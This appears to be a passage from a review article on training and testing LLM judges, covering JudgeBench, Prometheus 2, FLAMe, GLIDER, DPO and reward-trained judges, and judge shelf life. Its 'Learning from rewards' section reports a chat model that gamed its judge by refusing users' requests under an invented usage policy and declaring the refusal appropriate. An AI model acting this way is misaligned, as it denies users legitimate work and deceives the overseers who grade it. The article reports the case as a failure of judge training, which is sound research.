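A preprint of the study also proposed a remedy called CascadedEval, in which a fine-tuned evaluator grades everything and then sends the half of its verdicts in which it is least confident to GPT-4. Huang and colleagues dropped the method from the published version and listed the lack of a solution among the study's limitations.

The method measures confidence by entropy, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens and high when it spreads the probability widely:

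H = −(1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v)

Here T is the number of tokens in the output, and p_t(v) is the probability of token v at step t. For a one-token output with three candidates, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39, while 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give 1.08.

A model may also be certain for reasons unrelated to its training as a judge, so CascadedEval subtracts the base model's entropy on the same output. If the base model gives the three candidates equal probability, its entropy is 1.10, and the difference is −0.71 for the confident verdict and −0.02 for the doubtful one. A large negative difference means that fine-tuning made the model much more certain, which suggests that the case resembles the training data.

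A fair test of the method compares it with giving GPT-4 a random half of the cases. The random column below shows this baseline, calculated as the average of the evaluator's accuracy and GPT-4's.

| Test | JudgeLM-7B alone | Random half to GPT-4 | Least confident half to GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench | 82.8% | 90.8% | 96.4% | 98.8% |
| JudgeLM's pairs | 82.4% | 83.3% | 84.5% | 84.2% |
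| PandaLM's pairs | 68.2% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| Auto-J's pairs | 45.3% | 51.1% | 54.1% | 56.9% |

Choosing the more confident half of the judgments gained 1 to 6 points over choosing a random half, with the largest gain on the safety test. Subtracting the base model's entropy contributed little. On SALAD-Bench, it lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on its more confident half from 95.1% with plain entropy to 91.6%, although the correction should have helped most there because SALAD-Bench is the test least like JudgeLM's training data.

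CascadedEval halves the bill for GPT-4 but gives up much of the privacy and stability that made an open judge attractive.

The same idea works with much stronger judges. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV, a cheap hosted service that returns a probability for each allowed label without writing any text. The study accepted JEV's confident verdicts and passed the rest to OpenAI's GPT-6. On 1,610 new pairs, this sent 31% of cases to GPT-6 and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. JEV's confidence was a less reliable sign of a correct verdict when the wrong answer was written in a more elaborate style. LLMBar had tested the evaluators of 2023 on the same kind of pair.

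A judge that outputs only labels can handle more than one task. JEV is a classifier that can only choose among labels, but the same service compared answers, checked claims against evidence and matched final answers to a reference. Each prompt described the task and the labels.

### JudgeBench and the 25% coin-flipper

The cross-tests changed the format but kept the questions fairly easy. In October 2024, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues did nearly the opposite with *JudgeBench*. They ran each evaluator with its official prompt for pairs, but the answers were hard to judge. Each of the 350 pairs had one objectively correct answer and one with a mistake that was hard to find.

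JudgeBench builds its pairs from difficult questions with known answers, each of which GPT-4o answered several times. It keeps the questions that GPT-4o got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. The idea is that a model that can't reliably solve a problem will also struggle to recognise the right solution. The set has 154 pairs on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

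Because one model wrote both answers, their style and length reveal little about which is correct. Correct answers averaged 562 tokens and incorrect ones 561. Tan and colleagues also removed answers that an automatic checker had marked wrong only for their format. In one case, GPT-4o picked the right option in an anatomy question but wrote "IIIIi" instead of the "IIIII" the checker expected.

The method puts the model that wrote the answers at a disadvantage. Claude-3.5-Sonnet judged 64.3% of the GPT-4o pairs correctly, but only 44.8% of a second set built from its own answers.

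Each judge compares every pair twice, with the order swapped. It gets the point if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie once. Any other combination counts as wrong.

Under this rule, a judge that flips a coin for each verdict scores 25%, because it is right in both orders with probability ½ × ½. A judge that chooses at random among the first answer, the second answer and a tie scores 33%, with 1/9 from being right twice and 2/9 from being right once with a tie. A judge that always picks the first answer scores zero. Guessing would score 50% only if the judge guessed once per pair and kept that guess in both orders.

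Tan and colleagues nevertheless use 50% as the level of random guessing, and describe most of the fine-tuned evaluators as scoring significantly below it. The table shows their scores and the faults that lowered them. Prometheus 2 was trained on pairs as well as single answers. Skywork-Critic is a newer evaluator based on Meta's Llama 3.1.

| Evaluator | Score | Ties, of 700 verdicts | Unreadable, of 700 verdicts | Pairs with inconsistent verdicts |
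|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM-7B | 13.14% | 479 | 62 | 29.14% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 25.14% | 72 | 0 | 59.71% |
| JudgeLM-33B | 35.71% | 92 | 0 | 38.00% |
| Auto-J-13B | 36.57% | 33 | 0 | 43.71% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 34.86% | 0 | 73 | 52.29% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 40.29% | 0 | 41 | 40.00% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B, further trained | 39.43% | 0 | 246 | 43.71% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 53.43% | 0 | 0 | 18.86% |
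| Skywork-Critic 70B | 57.43% | 0 | 0 | 18.29% |

Random guessing would score 25% on average, varying by about 2.3 points either way over 350 pairs, so Prometheus 2 7B's 34.86% is well above chance. JudgeLM-7B did no better than chance. PandaLM scored even lower because it declared a tie in 479 of 700 verdicts, and a tie in both orders always counts as wrong.

The unreadable verdicts of Prometheus 2 included "10/10", "3" and "Neither A nor B". The first two look like scores for a single answer, which suggests that the two kinds of training sometimes interfered with each other. The further-trained version gave 246 unreadable verdicts. (The text of the paper puts the number at 215, but that is how often this evaluator chose the second answer, and only 246 makes the row add up to 700.)

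That evaluator still judged 138 pairs correctly. If each correct pair required two readable verdicts, as the scoring rule implies, at least 276 of its 454 readable verdicts (61%) were right. Constrained decoding would probably have raised its score, since more than a third of its verdicts were unreadable.

JudgeLM and PandaLM had context windows of only 2,048 tokens, and the question and two long answers often exceeded that limit. Tan and colleagues cut the beginnings of the answers to make them fit, keeping the ends because the final result usually appears there. The two evaluators therefore had to judge some solutions without seeing the first steps.

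Lack of subject knowledge also limits a judge, whatever its training. Fine-tuning a 7B model on GPT-4's verdicts on everyday questions can teach it the form of a verdict, but not how to find the error in a competition problem. When the researchers had general-purpose models solve the JudgeBench questions, most models scored about as well at solving them as at judging answers to them. GPT-4o solved 54.57% of the questions and judged 56.57% of the pairs correctly, and Claude-3.5-Sonnet scored about 64% at both. Gemini-1.5-Pro was the main exception, solving 40.29% and judging 47.14% correctly.

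### Prometheus 2 against its own base model

JudgeBench also provides the comparison before and after fine-tuning that the cross-tests lacked. Tan and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-Instruct, the base model of Prometheus 2 7B, with two grading prompts. It scored 7.43% with a short prompt that asked only for a choice, and 6.57% with a longer one that required it to write its own answer first.

They compare these scores with 38.31% for Prometheus 2, its score on the knowledge questions alone. Mistral's figures correspond to 26 and 23 correct pairs out of 350, so they must cover the whole set. Prometheus 2 scores 34.86% on the whole set, which is still a large improvement over Mistral.

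Most of that improvement came from fine-tuning the model to stop defaulting to one verdict. Mistral chose answer A in 624 of 700 verdicts with the short prompt and declared a tie in 618 with the longer one. These verdicts were readable but carried almost no information. A correct pair requires the judge to choose answer B once, so at most 76 pairs could have been correct under the short prompt, and Mistral got 26 right. The comparison shows that fine-tuning made the model choose between the answers, but it can't show how much better the model became at choosing.

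Skywork-Critic gives a cleaner comparison because Llama 3.1 could already judge when prompted. Fine-tuning raised the 8B model from 40.86% to 53.43% and the 70B model from 52.29% to 57.43%. On coding, the 8B model stayed at 33.33% and the 70B model dropped from 52.38% to 47.62%, although 42 pairs are too few to support a firm conclusion. The prompts also differed, so fine-tuning may not explain all of the overall improvement.

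A later comparison supports this. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested six fine-tuned judges, including Prometheus 2 7B and Skywork-Critic 8B, against their base models and found that the fine-tuned versions judged better in most cases. Fine-tuning usually makes a small model a better judge, but not necessarily better than a larger model that is only prompted.

JudgeBench also included reward models, which give each answer a number instead of writing a verdict. A Skywork reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.29%, above every fine-tuned evaluator in the table. But a reward model scores each answer separately, so swapping the order can't change its choice, and one that scored answers at random would get 50%. Its lead over Skywork-Critic 8B is therefore partly due to this guaranteed consistency.

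### Open reasoning models overtake the evaluators

Reasoning models, which write many intermediate steps before they answer, did far better on JudgeBench. All the general-purpose models below used the longer of the two grading prompts.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B, fine-tuned | 55.84% | 55.10% | 73.21% | 47.62% | 57.43% |
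| Llama-3.1-405B, open | 55.84% | 54.08% | 69.64% | 50.00% | 56.86% |
| DeepSeek-R1, open, reasoning | 59.09% | 82.65% | 80.36% | 92.86% | 73.14% |
| o3-mini (high), closed, reasoning | 67.53% | 89.80% | 87.50% | 100.00% | 80.86% |

DeepSeek-R1, an open model not fine-tuned as a judge, beat the best fine-tuned evaluator by almost 16 points. Its lead was 45 points on coding and only 3 on knowledge. Extra reasoning helps a judge check a program or a logic puzzle, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

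*CodeJudgeBench* (2026) tested 26 judges on programming tasks and found that Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, could outperform non-reasoning models of up to 70B parameters. But all 26 judges could change their verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, renamed variables or added misleading comments to the code.

By the spring of 2026, the best open models were well ahead of these scores. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 prompted judges on JudgeBench. MiniMax M2.7 matched the correct label on 86.8% of pairs, Kimi K2.5 on 86.4% and GPT-oss 120B on 85.4%, while the best closed model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 96.4%. These figures come from a single verdict per pair, for which random guessing would score 50%, so they aren't comparable with the tables above. GPT-4o, for example, scored 66.7% here and 56.57% under the stricter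 rule, though the prompts may also have differed.

Qwen3-8B reached only 64.5% in the same study and had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges. Norman and colleagues note that their judges produced short verdicts, so the model may not have used the reasoning that helped it on code.

Judges that did well on ordinary chat answers did not always do well on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, and nearly last on JudgeBench. Li, Miao and colleagues found a similar pattern with JEV, which came within about three points of GPT-6 when the verdict could be reached from the text alone but trailed it by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles. Their cascade recovered 94% of the gap between the two judges on JudgeBench, but it had to send 65% of the pairs to GPT-6. On RewardBench, an easier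 collection, it sent 25%.

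## 2024 to 2026: evaluators trained on more schemes, scales and methods

The cross-tests of 2024 showed that skill in one scoring scheme did not carry over to another. Developers mostly responded by training evaluators on more kinds of grading, which worked for the kinds they added. By the end of 2024, small open evaluators could score single answers, compare pairs and use two or three rating scales. It's less clear whether they could use a scale missing from their training data, because their developers mostly tested them on familiar ones.

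### Prometheus 2 and merged weights

The first Prometheus could only score single answers. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) added pairwise comparison and still let users write their own criteria. It reused the first model's training data, which has 20,000 instructions, each with five answers written to deserve the scores 1 to 5. Pairing the five answers gives ten pairs per instruction and 200,000 in total. The answer with the higher score wins, and GPT-4 wrote a new comparison of the two answers to precede each verdict. Because the five answers all have different scores, the pairs include no ties, and Prometheus 2 did not learn to declare them.

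The obvious next step would have been joint training, which mixes both kinds of examples and trains one model on them. Kim and colleagues instead trained two copies of the same base model, one on single answers and one on pairs, and then averaged their weights:

θ_final = α × θ_single + (1 − α) × θ_pair

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights, and α is the share that comes from the single-answer copy. If a weight is 0.54 in the single-answer copy and 0.48 in the pairwise copy, an α of 0.5 gives 0.51. The same calculation applies to each of the billions of weights, with no further training. Both copies have to start from the same model, since otherwise there is no reason for a given weight to have a similar function in each.

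The final models use a variant called DARE, which works on the changes that training made to the base model. It drops some of these changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate before combining them. For the 7B model this was only slightly better than the plain average. Another variant, task arithmetic, often produced an evaluator that answered a pairwise prompt with a whole number, so merging can also mix up the two schemes. (The formula printed for task arithmetic simplifies to the plain average, so the experiment must have scaled the changes differently.)

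The table compares the merged models with the alternatives. Single-answer figures are average Pearson correlations with GPT-4's scores on three tests, and pair figures are average agreement with human choices on three other tests, without ties.

| Training | Mistral-7B, single answers | Mistral-7B, pairs | Mixtral-8x7B, single answers | Mixtral-8x7B, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted only | 0.417 | 64.06% | 0.541 | 74.56% |
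| Single answers only | 0.539 | 64.82% | 0.625 | 64.40% |
| Pairs only | – | 72.61% | – | 75.36% |
| Both, joint training | 0.485 | 73.06% | 0.595 | 75.29% |
| Both, merged | 0.624 | 73.50% | 0.670 | 79.15% |

(One of the three correlations behind the 0.624 is lower in the paper's main results. With that value the average would be 0.610, which is still the best in its column.)

Kim and colleagues conclude that joint training makes the two tasks interfere with each other. The table supports this for single answers, where at both sizes joint training did worse than training on single answers alone. For pairs, joint training made almost no difference.

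The merged models did best in every column. The most surprising gain is in single-answer scoring, where the 7B model's correlation rose from 0.539 to 0.624 after merging with a copy that had trained only on pairs. Merging didn't help when both copies had trained on single answers with different random seeds. The correlation was then 0.517, slightly lower than for one copy alone. The researchers can't fully explain why merging works. Their best guess is that the two schemes are similar enough to combine but different enough to interfere with each other during joint training.

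Mixtral's accuracy on pairs of answers fell by ten points after training on single answers only, but this doesn't show whether it lost the ability to follow a pairwise prompt. The trained evaluator probably scored the two answers separately, as in a related test by the same researchers. On a five-point scale, many pairs would then get equal scores and count as errors.

Prometheus 2 also agreed with people more closely than the first Prometheus did. On FLASK, the larger version's scores correlated with human scores at 0.555, compared with 0.449 for the first Prometheus-13B and 0.679 for GPT-4. Some of the improvement came from a better base model. Mixtral, the base of the larger Prometheus 2, reached 0.420 when only prompted, while Llama-2-Chat-13B, the base of the first Prometheus, reached 0.263. Those two figures overstate how well the base models judge, because the researchers repeated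 each prompt until the output contained a readable score.

### Still five points and no ties

Prometheus 2 can grade in only two formats. It gives a single answer a whole number from 1 to 5, or compares two answers and picks A or B. Kim and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a user might want a ten-point scale, a ranking of five answers or a checklist. In their view, open models can't grade well without training, but training on one or two formats makes them less able to grade in others. They suggest training an evaluator for each new format and merging it in. This might well work, but someone would have to build training data for each format, and a user still couldn't get a new format by describing it in the prompt.

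Users have mostly kept the scoring scale that came with an evaluator. In *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, Sardana (2025) compared ways to catch wrong answers from systems that look up documents before they respond. Sardana ran the larger Prometheus 2 on six datasets with its five-point prompt, changing only the descriptions of the scores. For questions about medical research, a 1 meant that the response contradicted the source or made things up, and a 5 meant that it reflected the evidence precisely and with suitable caution.

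The study measured how often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one. This depends only on the order of the scores, so a judge with a five-point scale could be compared directly with judges that output a probability. Subject matter limited Prometheus 2 more than the scale did. It was one of the two best methods on medical research and on simplified explanations of complicated topics, but it did worse than GPT-4o-mini with a simple grading prompt on two sets of financial questions, and it was of little use on questions that required counting or arithmetic.

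This study's overall ranking calls for some caution because Cleanlab, the company that hosts the code, also makes the method that came first or close to first on all six datasets. Prometheus 2 also had to work without a reference answer, since a live system doesn't have one. Kim and colleagues had found that removing the reference answer lowered the larger model's correlation with human scores on FLASK from 0.555 to 0.411.

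### FLAMe and a hundred grading tasks

In *Foundational Autoraters*, Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) gathered 5.3 million human judgments from published datasets and turned them into 102 grading tasks. They trained FLAMe, an evaluator based on Google's closed model PaLM-2-24B, on these tasks.

All FLAMe's prompts share one layout, but each starts with instructions written for its task. In one task, the model must answer Yes or No to whether an article fully supports a summary. In others, it gives a rating on a five-point scale or picks the better of two responses. Several tasks can use the same text. For example, one dataset has separate human ratings of each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and each of these became a separate task. FLAMe's training data therefore includes the same response with different scores under different criteria, which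 Prometheus's training data never does. A model could not predict all of those scores correctly without using the instructions.

Vu and colleagues tested FLAMe on 12 benchmarks, 11 of which they had kept out of training. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs, FLAMe's accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 62.9% for its base model and 84.7% for GPT-4o.

The test most relevant to flexibility used a dataset of summaries. FLAMe had trained on people's choices between pairs of these summaries, but not on their ratings of single ones. It scored 48.0% at predicting those ratings, compared with 13.3% for its base model, 46.5% for GPT-4 and 50.8% for Llama-3-70B. With at most 256 examples, the standard error is about 3 points, so FLAMe, GPT-4 and Llama were roughly level. This is good evidence that FLAMe could rate single texts from a dataset it had seen only as pairwise comparisons. It isn't a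 test of a new scheme, because FLAMe had rated many other single texts in training, and Vu and colleagues did not set it up as a test of a new rating scale.

Another 50 steps of training on four pairwise datasets raised FLAMe's RewardBench score to 87.8% and its accuracy on the single-summary ratings to 53.1%. But on a test of choosing between two continuations of a text, its accuracy fell from 69.9% to 57.5%. Even brief specialised training can apparently make a broad evaluator worse at some tasks, although this was another small test.

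### GLIDER and its three scales

*GLIDER* (Deshpande, Ravi and colleagues, 2024) describes an evaluator trained on deliberately varied rating scales. Most of its developers work at Patronus AI, a company that sells evaluation tools. They started with Phi-3.5-mini, an open Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights, and used Llama-3.1-70B to generate most of the training examples. These cover 183 criteria, and each uses a randomly chosen scale of 0 to 1, 1 to 3 or 1 to 5. The developers also randomly varied the names of the parts of the prompt, so that GLIDER wouldn't depend on the text to grade always having the same label.

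GLIDER writes its reasons, then lists the words in the text that most influenced it, and finally gives the score. In the table, the first column of figures shows the average correlation with reference scores, mostly from people, on single answers. The second shows the F1 score on a test of whether responses follow precise instructions, where each verdict must be 0 or 1.

| Judge | Single answers, five-point scale | Following instructions, 0 or 1 |
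|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 0.328 | 0.344 |
| Flow Judge, 3.8B | 0.422 | 0.592 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.370 | – |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.458 | – |
| GLIDER, 3.8B | 0.534 | 0.654 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted | 0.536 | 0.651 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.548 | 0.661 |

Flow Judge is another fine-tuned evaluator with the same base model as GLIDER. The second column has no figures for Prometheus 2 because that model doesn't support binary ratings, as Deshpande and colleagues note. GLIDER performed nearly as well as models many times its size and could also give binary ratings.

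These tests used only scales from GLIDER's training data, with five points for single answers and a binary choice for pairs. They therefore can't show whether the model learned a general rule, which is to read the range in the prompt and spread its scores over it, or learned to score each of its three training scales separately, using the prompt only to recognise which one applies. Only a test on a scale kept out of training, such as 0 to 10, could distinguish the two. A model that learned the general rule would use all eleven scores, while one that learned each scale separately might fall back on 1 to 5.

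GLIDER could also apply its rubric too literally. In one example, it had to grade a question in Turkish about whether doctors give a certain medicine to children under 11. The rubric assigned 0 to false information and 1 to correct information, but did not cover text that makes no claim. GLIDER treated the question as an unsupported medical statement. Deshpande and colleagues advise users to specify too much rather than too little, and to add such neutral cases to the rubric as they find them.

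### Learning from wrong verdicts

The evaluators of 2023 learned by imitation, from verdicts that they were supposed to copy. Preference optimisation also uses verdicts to avoid. Each training example contains a prompt, a good output and a bad one. In the most common version, direct preference optimisation or DPO, the loss is:

Loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad))])

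Here p is the probability that the model now gives to an output, p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and β controls how strongly the difference counts. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start p equals p₀, so both ratios are 1, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good output and halves that of the bad one, with β at 1, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. Unlike imitation, which only raises the probability of the recorded text, DPO teaches the model the difference between a right verdict and a plausible wrong one.

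*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* compares the two methods in a controlled experiment. The researchers had GPT-4o judge pairs of answers to mathematics problems several times each. They kept the pairs for which GPT-4o had given both right and wrong verdicts, so that every method could train on the same pairs. Imitation used only the right verdicts, DPO used both kinds, and a combined method added the two losses. The table gives accuracy on new problems. As on JudgeBench, a verdict had to be right in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

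| Base model | Untrained | Imitation | DPO | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.76% | 42.21% | 40.91% | 59.27% |
| Ministral-8B | 29.14% | 43.90% | 59.15% | 60.86% |
| Mistral-24B | 38.03% | 47.70% | 69.73% | 71.14% |

The combined method was best for all three models. DPO alone was far better than imitation for two of them, but Llama needed both. Learning from wrong verdicts clearly helps a judge's accuracy. But all the prompts had the same wording and allowed the same two outputs, so the experiment can't show whether DPO leaves a judge more flexible.

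### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own reasoning and verdict, and a program rewards it if the verdict is right, so training doesn't require recorded explanations. Developers trained two 2025 evaluators, J1 and JudgeLRM, this way. In the master's thesis *Towards Unified Evaluation in Open QA*, Hu (2025) argues that evaluators trained by imitation can only copy existing judgments. Hu trained a 3-billion-weight judge on both single answers and pairs, with a different reward for each scheme.

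Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, describe more precisely what the reward stage adds. They trained open Qwen3 models to give single answers a score from 0 to 9, with the much larger open model gpt-oss-120b as the standard. The judges first imitated the larger model's reasoning and scores, then trained on this reward:

Reward = 1 − (judge's score − correct score)² / 81, or −1 if the output has no valid score

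If the correct score is 7, a judge gets a reward of 1 for a 7, 0.95 for a 5 and 0.40 for a 0. An unreadable verdict gets −1, much less than any wrong score. The training method, GRPO, samples eight outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If seven outputs give a 5 and the eighth never ends, the seven each get +0.38 and the eighth gets −2.65, so the strongest training signal from that prompt is to finish with a valid score.

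After the judges were trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, 5–10% of their outputs were malformed, for example because they repeated themselves endlessly. Further training with rewards reduced this to less than 1%, and Liu and colleagues found that most of the improvement from this stage came from better formatting. Judges trained only on rewards, without the imitation stage, were much less useful for training other models.

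Training a judge with rewards doesn't by itself solve the problem of a constant template. The single-answer judges in this study always scored from 0 to 9, so a judge that had memorised the range would get the same rewards as one that read it in the prompt.

Liu and colleagues also used their judges to train chat models. With a judge that scored directly, without reasoning first, the chat models learned to earn high scores from that judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b kept falling. With a reasoning judge, they earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b too, but one model based on Llama-3.1-8B did so by refusing the user's request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and adding a note that the refusal was appropriate. This also fooled GPT-4.1, the usual judge on the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, where the model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini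 2.0 Flash. The grading prompt already contained a rule against outputs designed to win high scores. A judge that agrees closely with a stronger one on ordinary answers can still be fooled by the same tricks.

### Whether the newer methods preserve instruction-following

These methods may do less damage than imitation. DPO measures changes against the starting model, and its loss flattens out once the gap between good and bad outputs is large, so there is little pressure to change the model further. Reinforcement learning works on text the model already tends to write. As further precautions, Vu and colleagues added ordinary instructions with human-written responses to FLAMe's training data, and Deshpande and colleagues trained GLIDER for only one pass through its data before the preference stage.

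There is little evidence on whether preference optimisation and reinforcement learning preserve a model's ability to follow ordinary instructions better than imitation does, because nearly all the tests of these evaluators are judging tasks. GLIDER's developers trained it in one language and argue that it kept its base model's other languages. On a multilingual test, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.545, compared with 0.290 for the base model. But that test asks GLIDER to grade text, as its training did, and the developers didn't compare it with a version trained for longer or without the preference stage. FLAMe's 12 benchmarks are also all grading tasks, so they can't show what the added instructions preserved. A direct test would give a model ordinary instructions, such as writing a list of exactly six items, before and after each kind of judge training.

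### The shelf life of a trained judge

A fine-tuned evaluator can also go out of date even if its prompt stays the same, because it learns from the mistakes of particular models and newer models make different ones. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* is an attempt to measure this.

The researchers collected answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems from nine open models and grouped the models by accuracy. The weaker group, which included Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B, solved 17–26% of the problems, and the stronger group, which included Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, solved 42–50%. The weaker models were mostly the older ones, so the two groups represent older and newer models. The researchers paired one correct answer with one incorrect answer from the same model, as JudgeBench does. They trained one set of judges on the older models' answers and another on the newer models' answers,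 with 70,000 examples each.

The table gives accuracy on problems that were not in the training data, for judges trained with the combined method.

| Base model and training data | Older models' answers | Newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 30.79% | 27.76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, older answers | 58.47% | 55.29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, newer answers | 57.60% | 59.27% |
| Ministral-8B, untrained | 33.81% | 29.14% |
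| Ministral-8B, older answers | 56.72% | 53.26% |
| Ministral-8B, newer answers | 58.82% | 60.86% |
| Mistral-24B, untrained | 40.75% | 38.03% |
| Mistral-24B, older answers | 71.41% | 65.21% |
| Mistral-24B, newer answers | 68.52% | 71.14% |

Judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones in all nine combinations of base model and training method, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The study concludes that such judges are not future-proof, but untrained models dropped almost as much, by an average of 3.5 points compared with 3.6 for the trained judges. Most of the drop is probably because the newer answers come from stronger models, whose mistakes are harder to spot.

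Retraining gives better evidence because it compares two judges on the same test. On newer answers, judges trained on newer answers beat those trained on older ones in all nine combinations, by 0.3 to 7.6 points and 4.1 on average. An old judge's accuracy therefore doesn't collapse when new models arrive, but training on newer answers would raise it. The paper attributes the largest gain, 7.6 points, to Mistral-24B with DPO and infers that larger judges benefit more. However, its table of raw accuracies shows that gain for Ministral-8B with the combined method. Mistral-24B with DPO gained only 4.4 points, about the same as Ministral-8B with DPO.

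Judges transferred more easily to older answers than to newer ones. On older answers, judges trained on newer answers were between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than judges trained on the older ones. Replacing an old evaluator with a retrained one would therefore sacrifice little performance on older answers.

Training the old judge a bit more on newer answers takes less compute than training a new one. The researchers tried this with DPO and describe it as a good compromise, but the raw accuracies are less encouraging. On newer answers, the extra training raised Llama's accuracy by 3.3 points and Mistral-24B's by 0.7, and left Ministral's unchanged. All three were still about 4 points behind judges trained on newer answers from the start.

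The trained judges' clearest weakness was on new problems. The researchers tested judges on problems from the training data, with newly sampled answers, and on problems the judges had never seen. The untrained models' scores on the two sets differed by at most 1.7 points, so the sets were similar in difficulty. The trained judges did worse on the unseen problems in 17 of 18 comparisons. The largest drop was from 81.31% to 71.14%, for Mistral-24B with the combined method. A likely explanation is that the judges had partly memorised the solutions, since training had shown them which answer to each problem was correct.

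Even so, 71.14% is far above the 38.03% the same model scored before training, so most of what the judge learned carried over to new questions. The researchers found the same patterns on multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, but newer answers caused smaller drops there.

### FairJudge and its claim to generalise

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, ICML 2026) combines all three training methods. The team wanted a judge that adapts to different criteria, resists irrelevant cues and gives compatible verdicts when it scores answers separately and when it compares them. They started with three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model that also accepts images.

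FairJudge first learns to imitate judgments that come with an explicit rubric. DPO then teaches it to prefer verdicts that don't depend on things like the order, length or formatting of the answers. The last stage, GRPO, rewards correct verdicts in both schemes. Yang and colleagues call this a consistency reward, but their formula compares each verdict with stored reference scores, not with the model's own verdict in the other scheme. It rewards consistency only indirectly, because two correct verdicts can't contradict each other. FairJudge also learned to give either a full explanation or just the decision. Judging 1,000 examples took nearly 17 minutes with explanations and 79 seconds without them.

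The table compares the 8B version with its base model and a large prompted judge. All figures are percentages of agreement with the reference verdicts.

| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted | FairJudge-8B | DeepSeek-V3, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM's pairs, human labels | 69.63% | 76.83% | 64.76% |
| JudgeLM's test | 73.84% | 78.82% | 72.04% |
| FairJudge's own benchmark | 66.35% | 71.50% | 55.97% |
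| RewardBench | 82.08% | 84.79% | 83.34% |

(DeepSeek-V3 did about 11 points better on PandaLM's pairs in the cross-tests by Huang and colleagues, so its figures evidently depend a good deal on the prompt.)

Yang and colleagues take these results as a sign that the training generalises beyond one evaluation setup. Two of the four tests can't support that. FairJudge's training data and its own benchmark both came from JudgeLM's records, so that benchmark and JudgeLM's test are close to in-domain, as the researchers acknowledge for their benchmark. PandaLM's pairs are better evidence because people labelled them and they come from a different project. FairJudge made its largest gain over its base model, 7.2 points, on this test. On RewardBench, which also comes from elsewhere, it gained 2.7 points.

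FairJudge can therefore judge new pairs from new sources, a broader form of generalisation than the shelf-life study tested. But in both PandaLM and RewardBench, the judge chooses between two answers. None of FairJudge's results tables includes a new rating scale, or the same answers graded under two different rubrics, which would be the natural way to test whether it adapts to the user's criteria.

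The researchers also conclude from a set of image tasks that training as a judge did not harm the model's understanding. Average accuracy rose from 67.23% to 69.52%, although accuracy fell on three of the ten subsets. In these tasks the model again judges answers, this time about pictures, so the results can't show whether it still describes a picture or follows an ordinary instruction as well as before.

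FairJudge was modestly more consistent than its base model. Its separate scores and pairwise choices agreed in 65.52% of cases on its own benchmark, compared with 60.59% for the base model. In about a third of cases, switching from one scheme to the other would still produce a different winner, or a tie in place of a winner.

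## 2025 and 2026: do judges follow the rubric and the rating scale?

The FairJudge paper tests its model on new pairs of answers but never changes the rubric or the rating scale while keeping the answers the same. Several teams made such changes in 2025 and 2026, mostly with prompted judges. The better models largely followed the changes, but their scores also shifted with details that shouldn't matter, such as whether 5 or 1 is the top mark.

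### From a vague request to a full rubric

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025) had judges grade the same texts with increasingly detailed instructions. The shortest prompt asked only for a quality score from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). The next added the name of a criterion, such as "logicality". The longest also defined the criterion and described every score, with 1 for a story full of absurdities and 5 for one that made complete sense. The texts came from eight datasets with human ratings on 34 criteria, from the fluency of news summaries to the empathy of short stories.

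The researchers also tried a method with no grading prompt at all. It uses perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t)

T is the number of tokens in the text, and p_t is the probability that the model gave to token t after reading the task and the earlier tokens. A three-token answer whose tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 would have a perplexity of about 2.2. If each token had a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would be 10. A low value means that the text resembles what the model would have written, which the researchers treated as a sign of quality.

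The table gives each method's average Pearson correlation with human ratings.

| Judge | Quality only | Criterion named | Full rubric | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 | 0.295 |
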